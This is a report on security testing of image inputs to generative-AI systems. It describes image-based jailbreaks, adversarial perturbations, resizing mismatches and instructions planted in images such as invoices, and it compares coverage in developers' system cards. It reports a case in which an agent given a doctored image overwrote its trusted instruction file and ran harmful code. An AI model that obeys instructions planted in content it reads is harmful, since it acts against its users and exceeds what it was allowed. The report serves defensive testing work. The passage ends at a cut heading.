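# Security testing of image inputs to generative-AI systems: where it lags behind text, and what it would need to cover

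## How an image enters a generative-AI system and what can go wrong

Most generative-AI systems now accept images as well as text. People upload photographs and scanned pages, assistants fetch images from the web, and software agents take screenshots to see what is on a screen. These systems usually use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and responds with text or actions. Security testing of image inputs means systematically trying to make the system fail through an image, so that its developers learn of a weakness before someone exploits it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, listed testing models that combine several kinds of input as an open challenge.

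One example shows what needs testing. An office worker photographs a supplier's invoice, sends the photo to an assistant that can make payments, and types a short request to pay the invoice.

### From the file to the payment

The photograph arrives as a compressed file, which software first decodes into a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers for colour. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to Claude models, the service accepts four file formats, uses only the first frame of an animation and passes none of the file's metadata to the model. OpenAI's models also do not process metadata or file names. A note in the photograph's metadata would therefore not reach these models by this path, though other software might read it.

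The software then resizes the image if necessary. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives an example very close to the invoice, an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels. Claude takes images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels. The page would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, but models on the company's standard tier accept at most 1,568. The software shrinks the page to 924 by 1307 pixels and pads the bottom and right edges until both sides divide by 28, which leaves 33 × 47 = 1,551 patches. Newer Claude models take up to 4,784 patches and would receive the page at full size. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches and lets the developer choose a level of detail. Under OpenAI's rules, GPT-6 Astra receives the page at full size on the "high" setting and at about 362 by 512 pixels on "low". The worker sees the same invoice in every case, and an attacker can exploit the difference between what the worker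 sees and what the model receives.

The patches then go to the image encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). In the common design, which Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, the encoder converts each patch into a vector and then lets the vectors exchange information, so the vector for a patch in the middle of the invoice total also reflects the digits on either side. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring results down to 256 vectors. If the software fits an A4 invoice to that square, each vector covers about 13 by 19 millimetres of paper, enough for several lines of small print.

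A last conversion, the projection, puts these vectors into the format that the language model reads. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, isolated this step. They took a ready-made encoder and GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion parameters with no vision of its own, left both unchanged, and trained only a projector of 50 million parameters to sit between them. Their description of the whole system fits on one line:

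$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x))\,;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $q$ is the typed question and $a$ is the answer. The encoder $E$ turns the picture into patch vectors, the projector $P$ converts them, and the square brackets join them in one sequence with the vectors for the typed words. The language model $f$ computes how likely each answer is, given that sequence. A token is a word or fragment of a word, and its embedding is the vector that represents it. The model takes in the converted patches, in the paper's words, "exactly as if they were token embeddings".

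Vo also describes a different design, in which models use the image vectors through separate attention layers. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), mentions systems in which a specialist model first translates the picture into words. Text-recognition software could do this for an invoice.

The language model then produces its output one token at a time. The output may be a sentence for the worker or a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of the payment function, an amount and an account number. Ordinary software then executes the call. NIST counts this step among the sources of risk because the command can run without human supervision. The invoice can also influence later replies, since Claude keeps access to every image from earlier turns of a conversation.

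### Why words in a picture can work as orders

The worker meant the typed request as an instruction and the invoice as material to work on, but the row of vectors does not reliably record that difference. Developers can add markers to show where each part came from. However, the markers are tokens too, and they are only one of many parts of the input that affect the model's output.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says prompt injection is possible because language models only predict the next token and don't distinguish data from instructions. In the post's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. NIST gives much the same diagnosis and likens the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form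 and the database runs them. David C thinks that comparison is dangerous, because programmers can prevent SQL injection with a technique that guarantees the database will never treat a visitor's input as a command, and nobody has an equivalent guarantee for a language model. David C's view is more useful for testing, since a tester can only estimate how often an attack on a model works.

Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and they wrap untrusted text in tags. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. Tags are less precise with images, because a developer can mark an invoice as untrusted, but the same invoice may contain both the account number the assistant needs and a line it should ignore.

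People also want models to follow some of the instructions they find in pictures, which is a reason not to train them to ignore all of them. In one stage of training, Lee and colleagues turned 16,384 mathematics problems into images, and the typed prompt asked only for a solution to the problem in the picture. The system was rewarded for carrying out a task that came in through the image. They also measured how closely the average image vector and the average text vector align as they pass through GLM-5.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The figure rose from 0.02 at the start to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. A model could in principle use the wide gap at the start to tell pictures from typed text, but nothing in the design forces it to, and most of the gap is gone by the end.

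How much this matters depends on the tools the system can use. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. For the invoice assistant, that means assuming that anyone who can send the company an invoice has some chance of operating the payment function.

### Two attackers

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants help that the developer trained the model to refuse. The worker might photograph a handwritten request for such help and upload the photo instead of an invoice.

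In a prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in content the model processes, to divert it from the user's task. Here the attacker is the supplier, or someone who tampered with the supplier's paperwork, and the victim is the worker. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, because some people also use "prompt injection" for cases where users themselves override a developer's instructions.

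A forged invoice with a false account number is neither of these. It would fool a human clerk too, and an assistant that pays it has done what the worker asked. The attack becomes prompt injection when the page contains an instruction to the assistant, such as to pay a different account from the one on the invoice. A tester who treats both cases as prompt injection will end up measuring fraud detection.

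The difference also affects what a company can do after an attack. NIST lists banning as one response to users who attack a system directly, but banning the worker who uploaded a doctored invoice in good faith would achieve nothing.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason for white-box tests is to study worst cases. Many image systems fall in between because developers reuse encoders. Gemma 3 has the same SigLIP encoder as its sister model T5Gemma 2, and Lee and colleagues took theirs from another company's model, Kimi K2.6. An attacker may therefore have the encoder's weights but not those of the model that generates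 the answer. The supplier in the example may be unable to query the company's assistant at all, but could still practise on another product that runs the same model.

### Four kinds of failure

Mismatched preprocessing gives the model a different picture, or different extracted text, from what the worker saw. Perturbations are small computed changes to pixel values that alter the model's output but leave the invoice looking the same to a person. Harmful requests expressed through images are ones a user draws, photographs or typesets because the model would refuse them as typed text. Planted instructions are instructions that a third party puts in a picture someone else will submit. An attacker can combine these methods, for example by using a resizing mismatch to hide a planted instruction from the clerk who checks the invoice.

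All four can also affect systems that return a picture. OpenAI's GPT Image models take an uploaded image and a typed request and produce an edited version, and its main models can call them as a tool. Many such editors are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Liu and colleagues explain that the encoded inputs steer those steps. Other systems use a single model that both reads and produces image tokens. With any of these systems, the worker could ask for a new total on the supplier's invoice and get back a forged document, which a text-only filter could not check. Preprocessing can also differ between models. OpenAI's older gpt-image-1 scales an image's shortest side down to 512 pixels, while the company's comparable vision models scale it to 768. A picture that passes a test on the answering model may therefore reach the editing model in another form.

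### What makes it a security test

OWASP, a software-security non-profit, describes a sequence in its guidance *AI security testing* that goes from scope and threats to attack scenarios and their execution, then to repairs and a retest.

The threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they control and know, and what they want. Here the attacker might be a supplier who controls one picture, has no access to the weights and wants money sent to a second account. A test case is one specific trial of that threat, in which testers submit a particular invoice containing a planted instruction, together with a particular request. The success criterion defines what counts as a successful attack, and testers should set it beforehand. In this example, the assistant must call the payment function with the attacker's account number, and a reply that only mentions the planted instruction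 does not count.

The attack success rate is then the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so it is important to define an attempt. If testers submit 100 doctored invoices ten times each and see 30 wrong payments, the attack succeeded in 3% of submissions. If each wrong payment came from a different invoice, it also succeeded in 30% of scenarios.

The criterion for failure can change the result just as much. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests for models that handle images, counted both how often a harmful request got past a model's refusal and how often the response was harmful. One test replaced the sensitive object in a request with an illustration of it. Llama-3.2 let 56% of these requests through and GPT-4o 24%, which makes Llama-3.2 look more than twice as weak. Both gave harmful answers 11% of the time. Newer models have replaced both models,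 but testers still have to choose between these counts.

Testers then have to repeat the test after each change to the system. NIST points out that an evaluation captures a system's weaknesses at one moment, and that new attacks or further training can make it out of date. Image tests can also go out of date when resizing changes. Anthropic warns developers that switching to a model on a different resolution tier can quietly bring back resizing they thought they had avoided. The model then receives a different picture even though the invoice and the prompt are the same.

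Testing for these problems is different from testing accuracy. An accuracy test of the assistant would count how many totals it reads correctly from ordinary invoices, including creased and badly lit ones. Lee and colleagues ran a test of this sort by adding random noise to the pictures that accompany a set of exam questions. Moderate noise caused no clear loss of accuracy, but severe noise lowered it by 21 percentage points. Because attackers look for weak spots instead of changing pixels at random, a good score on such a test is little evidence that a model can withstand an attack. Xu and colleagues tested accuracy and safety separately and got different rankings. Of ten models that answer questions about images, Amazon's Nova Pro had the best average accuracy, 47%, over six sets of questions, some of them with distracting or misleading additions, but it gave harmful responses in 26% of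 the safety tests. GPT-4V scored 42% for accuracy and gave harmful responses in 1.4% of the safety tests.

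## What is tested today for text and for images

Most of what outsiders know about developers' testing comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests at release. Two cards from September 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, show a wide gap between text and images in testing for harmful requests, which both developers test mostly as text. The gap is much narrower for agents that work through a screen, since both developers test whether planted instructions can hijack these agents. The broad claim that developers neglect image inputs is therefore out of date for agents.

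This section compares the coverage of text and image testing, meaning which attacks the developers tried and in how many situations. A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested.

### Harmful requests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers vision in a few sentences and one table. The company sends the model forbidden requests that combine text with an image, in categories that include hate and erotic content, and measures how often the response is safe. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The card does not specify where the images came from, or whether the forbidden part of a request is in the image or the typed text. If a threat is typed next to a harmless photograph, the test cannot show whether writing it inside the photograph would get it past a refusal that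 typed text would trigger.

The test is also fairly old. OpenAI introduced it with ChatGPT agent, an assistant that could operate a visual browser, and the *ChatGPT agent System Card* dates from July 2025. OpenAI has replaced its text tests sooner. It built a set of harder conversations from real usage because models were close to the maximum score on its earlier standard tests, and it dropped two prompt-injection tests for the same reason. The ChatGPT agent test may still be hard, but attackers have had more than a year since it appeared to find new methods.

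Text gets two separate jailbreak tests. The first is a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Attacker models wrote these prompts, among them GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming system. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which helps to show whether the model has learned more than the habits of one opponent. OpenAI does not state the size of the set in its description, but the error margins allow an estimate. GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 57.0% of the cybersecurity prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.9% to 62.1%, or about 5.1 points either way. If the prompts count as independent trials, their number is roughly

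$$n \approx p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2 = 0.57 \times 0.43 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.051}\right)^2 \approx 360,$$

where $p$ is the refusal rate and $h$ is the margin. The same sum gives similar figures for the other four groups, so the whole set probably contains around 1,800 prompts.

The second jailbreak test uses attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. If the attacker gets ten attempts, the model must avoid giving unsafe help in all ten to pass. By contrast, OpenAI describes the image test as a set of requests and responses, with no attacker that revises a picture after a refusal.

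OpenAI also used a great deal of computing to attack Astra's safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. One measured part of that work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks. OpenAI's account of this work does not mention images, though the testers may have used some, and much of the work concerned software exploits, which are naturally text. The conversations drawn from real usage may also contain uploaded images, but the card gives no separate score for them, so a weakness confined to images might not show up in the average score.

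Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, covers harmful requests in more detail but describes no image set. Its single-message test spans 16 policy areas in seven languages. A set of harmless requests on the same subjects tests whether the model refuses too much. Anthropic also used 300 forbidden and 300 permitted prompts about elections, and 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests to a coding agent, each of which it ran ten times.

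For longer conversations, the company's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. One new set, on influence operations, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Because Claude models produce only text, the simulated user cannot photograph a handwritten note or draw a diagram, and a picture could enter the conversation only if the testers supplied it.

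Images come up once in the results. In its review of conversations about disordered eating, Anthropic reports that the new model was more willing than its predecessor to comment on a user's health when the user shared images of their body. The tests evidently included images, or at least conversations in which the user claimed to send them. But for long conversations on this subject, Anthropic relies on expert reading and publishes no score, so readers of the card can't tell how often the problem occurred or track it across models.

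Anthropic also tests harmful requests to agents that use a computer. This set has 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and the agent works through a graphical interface or a command line. The model may see many screenshots, but these show its working environment. The description does not suggest that the harmful request itself arrives as an image.

Anthropic tests how well Fable 5.1 works with images more systematically than it tests whether a harmful request in an image gets past the model's training. The same card lists four multimodal capability tests, including OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

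### Instructions planted where an agent will find them

The picture is different for prompt injection. The main tests in the Fable 5.1 card are these:

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts | Where the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 | 1,804 selected attacks, with results for up to 15 attempts | Code, software tools and graphical interfaces |
| Automated attacker, coding | 40 | 200 per scenario | Code |
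| Stronger automated attacker, coding | The same 40 | 200 per scenario | Code |
| Automated attacker, computer use | 14 | 200 per scenario | Graphical interface |
| Browser test | 110 | 10 per scenario | Web pages, seen through screenshots or page reads |

Gray Swan builds automated attack tools and runs public red-teaming competitions. Its automated attacker, Shade, learns from experience which injections work. A computer-use agent ordinarily reads both kinds of screen in the table, the desktop and the browser, as images. Anthropic runs these tests with and without its safeguards and uses a program to check whether the browser attacks succeeded. This is serious testing of a channel through which attackers could do real damage.

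It is still thinner than the testing of code. The number of scenarios limits what a good result can prove. Suppose testers could draw scenarios at random from everything an agent might meet, and no attack worked in any of them. With $N$ scenarios, the largest share of vulnerable situations that would still be consistent with this result, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

For 40 scenarios that is about 7%, and for 14 it is about 19%. A perfect score on the computer-use test would therefore be consistent with a weakness in almost one in five situations. Making 200 attempts per scenario does not reduce this uncertainty, because the attempts measure only how hard those 14 scenarios are to attack. Testers also choose scenarios by hand, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

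Test results also depend on how strong the attacker is. Gray Swan has built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic plans to use it as its main test for coding. Anthropic reports no such upgrade for computer use, so a low attack success rate there may partly reflect the older attacker. The difference could be large. In coding tests against Fable 5.1 without the injection filters, the stronger attacker raised the share of successful attempts from 9% to 57%.

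The computer-use test covers fewer situations than the first coding test (14 rather than 40), but it gives more direct evidence about Fable 5.1. According to the card, Anthropic runs Fable 5.1 with classifiers that send some requests to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The coding scenarios triggered these classifiers so often that, in the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and Fable 5.1 answered only 369 directly. In the computer-use test, only 10% of requests went to the older model.

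The browser test has the most scenarios, but it is unclear how many of its attacks were images. The attacks reached the model through "screenshots or page reads", and only a screenshot shows the model a picture of the text, since a page read supplies the text directly. Anthropic does not report how many attacks arrived each way, so the number of image attacks could be close to 110 or far below it. The attacks are also less adaptive than Shade's, because testers first developed them against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. This favours any model whose weaknesses differ from those of Opus 4.7.

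OpenAI tests agents too. It uses GPT-Red to generate indirect prompt injections, and it ran 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions on coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic reports results for these three settings separately, and found that most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use. OpenAI reports one overall success rate, which could make a model look safer in computer use than it is.

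Two further tests in the Astra card have the agent use a browser or workplace software. In one, the agent is browsing when it encounters a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI does not explain whether the agent reads the posts as text or from a screenshot. The other test gives the agent ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions in email, messaging and sales applications, and counts unintended outcomes such as unauthorized purchases. This second test is useful for an assistant that can pay invoices, but its difficulty comes from the task itself, since no attacker has tampered with what is on the screen.

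### What the screen tests leave out

Anthropic counts an injection test as a success for the attacker when the model follows the planted instruction. This measure works well for planted instructions but is of little use for perturbations, which might make an assistant misread an account number without giving it any instruction. In their accounts of these tests, neither developer mentions testing perturbations, or changing an image's size, format or compression to see whether an attack appears or disappears.

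How an image reaches the model also matters. The photographed invoice would be uploaded to the assistant, and OpenAI and Anthropic report no separate injection result for uploaded photographs or scanned pages. Some test scenarios may include them, for example as an attachment that an agent opens on a desktop. But the company that deploys the invoice assistant could not use a good result for agents in general to judge how often a doctored photograph succeeds, because the model might receive that photograph at a different size, with a different prompt around it and without the filters that inspect tool results.

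### Other models

The balance between text and image testing stayed the same when OpenAI later added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card. OpenAI repeated the same image test, and both models improved significantly on erotic content and had no statistically significant declines. It also repeated the tests with the fixed jailbreak set and adaptive attackers, as well as the injection tests.

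The number of browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests has varied. VentureBeat reports 129 web environments for Claude Opus 4.8, with attacks written by professional red-teamers, and The Decoder gives the same number for Claude Opus 5, whose card came out in July 2026. The set for Fable 5.1 has 110. A developer may remove scenarios that no longer work or that a new model has seen in training, so a smaller set does not necessarily mean weaker testing. But when the share of scenarios in which attacks succeed changes from one card to the next, the change may come from the set as well as from the model.

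Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, again covers coding and computer use, and reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements. This is a good reason to repeat the image tests, because a model that reads small or faint text better can also read more of what an attacker hides in a picture. Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) follows the new card's numbering and goes through the same main divisions on safeguards, agent safety and prompt injection.

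Google has published less, at least for Gemini 3, a model it has since replaced. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection than earlier models but gave no absolute success rates for each setting. VentureBeat also found that OpenAI did not separate the settings in its card for GPT-5.2. With so little detail, a reader cannot tell whether a developer tested screens thoroughly, briefly or not at all.

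### Shared benchmarks, bug bounties and unpublished work

A public benchmark can fill some of the gap, because it tests different developers' models against the same attacks. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan built its benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Competitors wrote attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked well across several of the target models. This selection makes the benchmark harder to dismiss as a set of tricks against one product, but it probably also favours some kinds of attack over others. A written instruction can work on any model that reads it, while a pattern of pixels tuned to one image encoder may work only on models that share that encoder, and would then be excluded.

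Models compared on the same benchmark may not all be tested on the same images. Anthropic notes that Gray Swan did not run the computer-use scenarios on Qwen 3.8, one of the models in its comparison, so that model's overall score covers a narrower set of situations than the other models' scores.

There are also public image tests for harmful requests, including the illustrated requests in MMDT, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues. Developers could run such a test alongside their text prompts and publish both results, which would show how much protection a model loses when part of the request is in an image.

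Companies also test their systems through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for working attacks. One of Anthropic's system cards has a section on a live bug bounty covering several settings in which its agents work, alongside the tests for coding, computer use and browsers. The Fable 5.1 card has no such section. How much a bounty adds to image testing depends on its rules, including whether a doctored photograph qualifies for payment and whether the attacker must make the agent take an action or only make it say something wrong.

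Developers surely do more testing than they publish, but outsiders can't count it. VentureBeat cites more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 external testers for the original GPT-5, but that total doesn't show how many hours went into images. The gap described here is therefore in published evidence, and the gap in actual testing could be smaller. Still, the company that wants to deploy the invoice assistant has only the published evidence to go on, and it would have to run most of the tests for uploaded pictures itself.

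## Why image inputs have been tested less

Developers publish the tests they ran but seldom explain the ones they left out, so explanations for the gap come mostly from researchers, benchmark designs and legal documents. People propose six causes: the field began with text, developers expected models to refuse harmful requests in images as they did in text, the number of possible images is enormous, image tests cost more, the law forbids some test material, and responsibility is split between companies. A rival explanation is that text attacks were cheaper and worked better, so testers were right to concentrate on them.

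### Text came first

The evidence for this cause is good, at least for public benchmarks and tools. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, write that safety evaluation of models that take images "remains text-centric". Three of the four earlier image benchmarks in their main comparison use the image to deliver a harmful request that would make sense without it. Another benchmark they mention, JailBreakV-28K, tests whether attacks on text models also work on models that take images.

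Security-testing tools show a similar pattern. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, compare six of them and list four as tools for language models. They built their own framework, also called AVISE, to automate such tests, partly because of the lack of security research on systems that combine images, text and sound. Yet the first test they built with it is a text jailbreak, which they ran on nine language models. Text was a reasonable place to start because they could adapt a published attack, but the choice also shows how existing work on text tends to lead to more.

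Some evidence counts against the claim that images have been tested less. A survey by Agarwal and Nene, which Lempinen and colleagues cite, found a broad range of methods for testing image-based generative systems and very few for text, audio or video. This is probably partly because research on attacking image models is older than chatbots. Researchers had already made image classifiers mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, for example. But those attacks test whether a model names an object correctly. They don't test whether a photographed request gets past a refusal, or whether instructions planted in an invoice can redirect a payment. So researchers did not neglect images in general, but they developed tests of refusals and planted instructions for text first.

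In some systems, vision is a late addition. When Lee and colleagues connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, they left the language model unchanged, so any safety training it had received could not have included images. A plausible inference is that commercial developers also wrote their policies and safety training for text first.

### Refusals learned in text

If developers expect a model to refuse a photographed request whenever it would refuse the typed version, they have little reason to test photographs. This cause is inferred, and developers' test designs are equally consistent with a shortage of time.

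The belief is partly reasonable. If a picture contains a harmful request only as written words, text-recognition software can extract the words and a text filter can check them. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which simple defences of this kind cut the success rate of such attacks to nearly zero.

It fails when the harm depends on the picture itself. Suppose a user uploads a technical drawing of something dangerous and asks how the parts fit together. The typed question is innocent, and the drawing contains no hidden message. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from cases like this, and an item qualifies only if it meets three conditions. A text-only model must fail to give the harmful answer however the question is paraphrased. A model that sees the picture must be able to give it. And the text-only model must still fail when it also receives a written description of the picture,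 which they express as

$$\mathbb{E}_{q'}\big[J(M_{\text{text}}(q' \oplus D_L(I)))\big] \approx 0.$$

Here $q'$ is a paraphrase of the question, $D_L(I)$ is a description of image $I$ of at most $L$ tokens, and $J$ is 1 if the answer achieves the harmful goal and 0 if it doesn't. $L$ is set at 512, and a longer description might be enough for some drawings. Still, a text test set cannot cover these cases, because the typed request contains nothing to refuse.

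Models may also treat words in an image differently from words in text. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, found that instructions in an image often fail to override the user's request. They suggest that models may get less training in following instructions from images than from text. If models also get less training in refusing requests from images, harmful requests would be more likely to succeed in images than in text, even though planted instructions would be less likely to. Chen and colleagues did not test whether harmful requests succeed more often in images, and a developer could not find out from text tests alone.

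### Three million values

A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has three values for each pixel, and each value usually has 256 levels. The number of possible images is

$$256^{1024 \times 1024 \times 3} = 256^{3{,}145{,}728} \approx 10^{7{,}575{,}668},$$

a number with more than seven and a half million digits. No test programme could cover a meaningful share of them.

Text, like images, has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. A vocabulary of $N$ tokens allows $N^L$ different strings of $L$ tokens. If $N$ is 200,000, there are about $10^{53}$ strings of ten tokens, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need around $10^{44}$ seconds to try them all. The universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. An image allows far more possibilities than a short prompt, but the difference has no practical effect on testing when both numbers are this large. Almost all possible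 images are also meaningless static.

People who test text inputs handle the large number of possible attacks by sampling. The inventors of one attack tried it in 560 versions, combining 40 scenarios with 14 kinds of harm. Lempinen and colleagues picked 25 of these by hand, choosing requests that would be harmful whatever the target model was for.

Image testers need a similar workable list. In the invoice example, the planted line could be printed, handwritten or part of a logo, large or small, and at the top, middle or bottom of the page. The page could be a scan, a phone photograph or a screenshot. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 pictures, fewer than many text test sets contain. The difficulty is knowing which variations matter, which only experiments can settle. Chen and colleagues found, for instance, that the position of the planted text affected how well their attack worked. Zhang and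 colleagues paired the same typed question with several different images, so the result depends less on any one picture.

Pixels are special in one respect, because an attacker can change them too slightly for a person to notice. This is a reason to run a particular kind of test, but it is a poor explanation for why image inputs have been tested less than text. Images computed to exploit this also failed on the other models that Chen and colleagues tried.

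### The cost of a picture

Image tests can take more work than text tests at several stages. People checked every candidate for Zhang and colleagues' benchmark to confirm that the text alone would not achieve the harmful goal and that the picture made it possible. The finished set has 440 items in 15 categories, or about 29 per category. OpenAI's fixed set of text jailbreaks, which attacker models wrote, is probably about four times as large. Zhang and colleagues also say that gathering a large collection of successful image jailbreaks is difficult and ethically challenging.

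Grading answers to image inputs can also take more work than grading answers to text. If a model replies that the second part slots into the first, a grader who hasn't seen the drawing can't tell whether the reply is dangerous or even correct. Instructions planted in an image are easier to test, because a program can check the payment an agent made without looking at the invoice that contained them. This may help explain why developers test images more thoroughly for agents than for harmful requests. Agents can also do more damage, which would be a good reason to test them first even if grading were equally difficult.

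Simulated users add another expense, because those in Anthropic's long conversation tests would need a second program to supply pictures.

The simplest image test uses software to print existing text prompts as pictures, much as Lee and colleagues did with mathematics problems. A developer with a large set of text prompts could make an image version of each for very little money. Cost can explain a shortage of realistic photographs and technical drawings, but it is a weak excuse for not testing plain printed text.

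Automation is also reducing the human work and computing that the harder tests require. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, with four billion parameters, to plan whole conversations in advance, including how to crop or alter the picture at each turn. It learned from a judge model's scores and needed no human examples of successful attacks. Planning ahead saves a great deal of computing, because exploring five options at each of five turns produces $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible conversations, while five complete plans need only $5 \times 5 = 25$ turns. A developer that can afford as much attack testing as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra can choose how much to spend on image tests.

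### Images that testers may not hold

The law is the best-documented cause of missing image tests. In many countries, testers may not make or possess child sexual abuse material, even to check that a system blocks it. The law is also the narrowest cause, since it restricts only a few kinds of picture. Testers can lawfully photograph a fake invoice, for example.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether an AI system can produce this material. The same applies to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent. According to the memorandum, developers therefore can't identify when their safeguards fail or check that a fix works.

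Testers in the United States face the same problem. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn describes people who test for this risk as working "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its state law on possession, but testers there are still subject to stricter federal law. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks federal policymakers for clear protections for "good-faith image-based red teaming", which means attacking a system with image inputs, or trying to make it generate prohibited images, in order to make it safer. It also asks states for a legal safe harbour for safety research. It cites figures from the campaign group Enough Abuse that 45 states had passed laws against AI-generated or computer-edited abuse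 material by August 2025. These laws are aimed at offenders, but without an exemption they could also make it illegal for testers to keep their results.

Companies partly work around the restrictions by testing lawful content and situations that resemble the real risk. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group that works on child protection, says this still gives useful information, but the legal limits reduce what testing can reveal. A safeguard may respond differently to a substitute than to illegal material. The guide also advises companies to decide in advance how to respond if a test unexpectedly produces illegal material, which they must report to the authorities.

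Britain has created a route to lawful testing through the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. Under the Act's commencement section, the testing provisions took effect at the end of June. They allow ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The government's press release on the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

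The power protects testers only once ministers have made regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve in draft, and have authorised particular testers. According to the memorandum, authorisation can come with conditions and fees, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. A company that relied on the Act alone to begin testing would be taking a serious legal risk. The Act also makes it an offence to possess or supply a model optimised to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet on abuse material explains that ministers can use the testing power to let suitable organisations hold such models for purposes such as measuring the models' capabilities.

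The British provision may leave a gap for image inputs. It defines testing as finding out whether technology could create prohibited material or help to create it. This definition suits tests of image generators and of editors that alter uploaded photographs. It less clearly covers tests of whether an assistant recognises an unlawful upload and declines to describe it, because the assistant creates no image. The scope of the defence will depend on the regulations and perhaps on the courts.

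None of these laws prevents a company from testing how a system responds to a doctored invoice or a photographed request for help with fraud. Testing text has legal limits too, since Britain criminalises possession of written guides to abusing children. The law explains the missing tests in a few very serious categories, but little of the gap elsewhere.

### Whose job it is

Several teams may build the system that processes an invoice image sent to a payment assistant. The model developer trains the model and may run filters around it. The company that builds the assistant writes the surrounding prompt and decides which tools the model can use. Another team may handle uploads, including decoding and resizing. Each team can test its own part without anyone testing the whole system.

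Chen and colleagues tested an attack on OpenClaw, an agent that they ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and connected to a public channel on the chat service Discord. When an outsider posted a doctored image, the agent overwrote a file of instructions that it trusted, and the outsider could then get it to run harmful code. Google could have tested whether the model obeyed the image, OpenClaw's makers could have tested the default permissions, and the person who set up the agent could have restricted who could post. A test that checked only the model's reply would have missed much of the damage.

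The tools can reinforce the division. AVISE sends its attacks to the target system's API. If testers point it at the model's API, the attacks bypass the application's upload handling, and testers won't find a resizing fault in that software.

The division of work is well documented, but its effect on testing is an inference, because nobody has compared companies that control the whole chain with companies that control only a part. There is also good reason to doubt that the division is the main cause, since OpenAI and Anthropic run their own assistants from upload to reply and still report no separate prompt-injection results for uploaded pictures. Poor coordination between teams inside one company would not easily explain the gap either, because the same teams also have to handle text documents.

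### The case for testing text first

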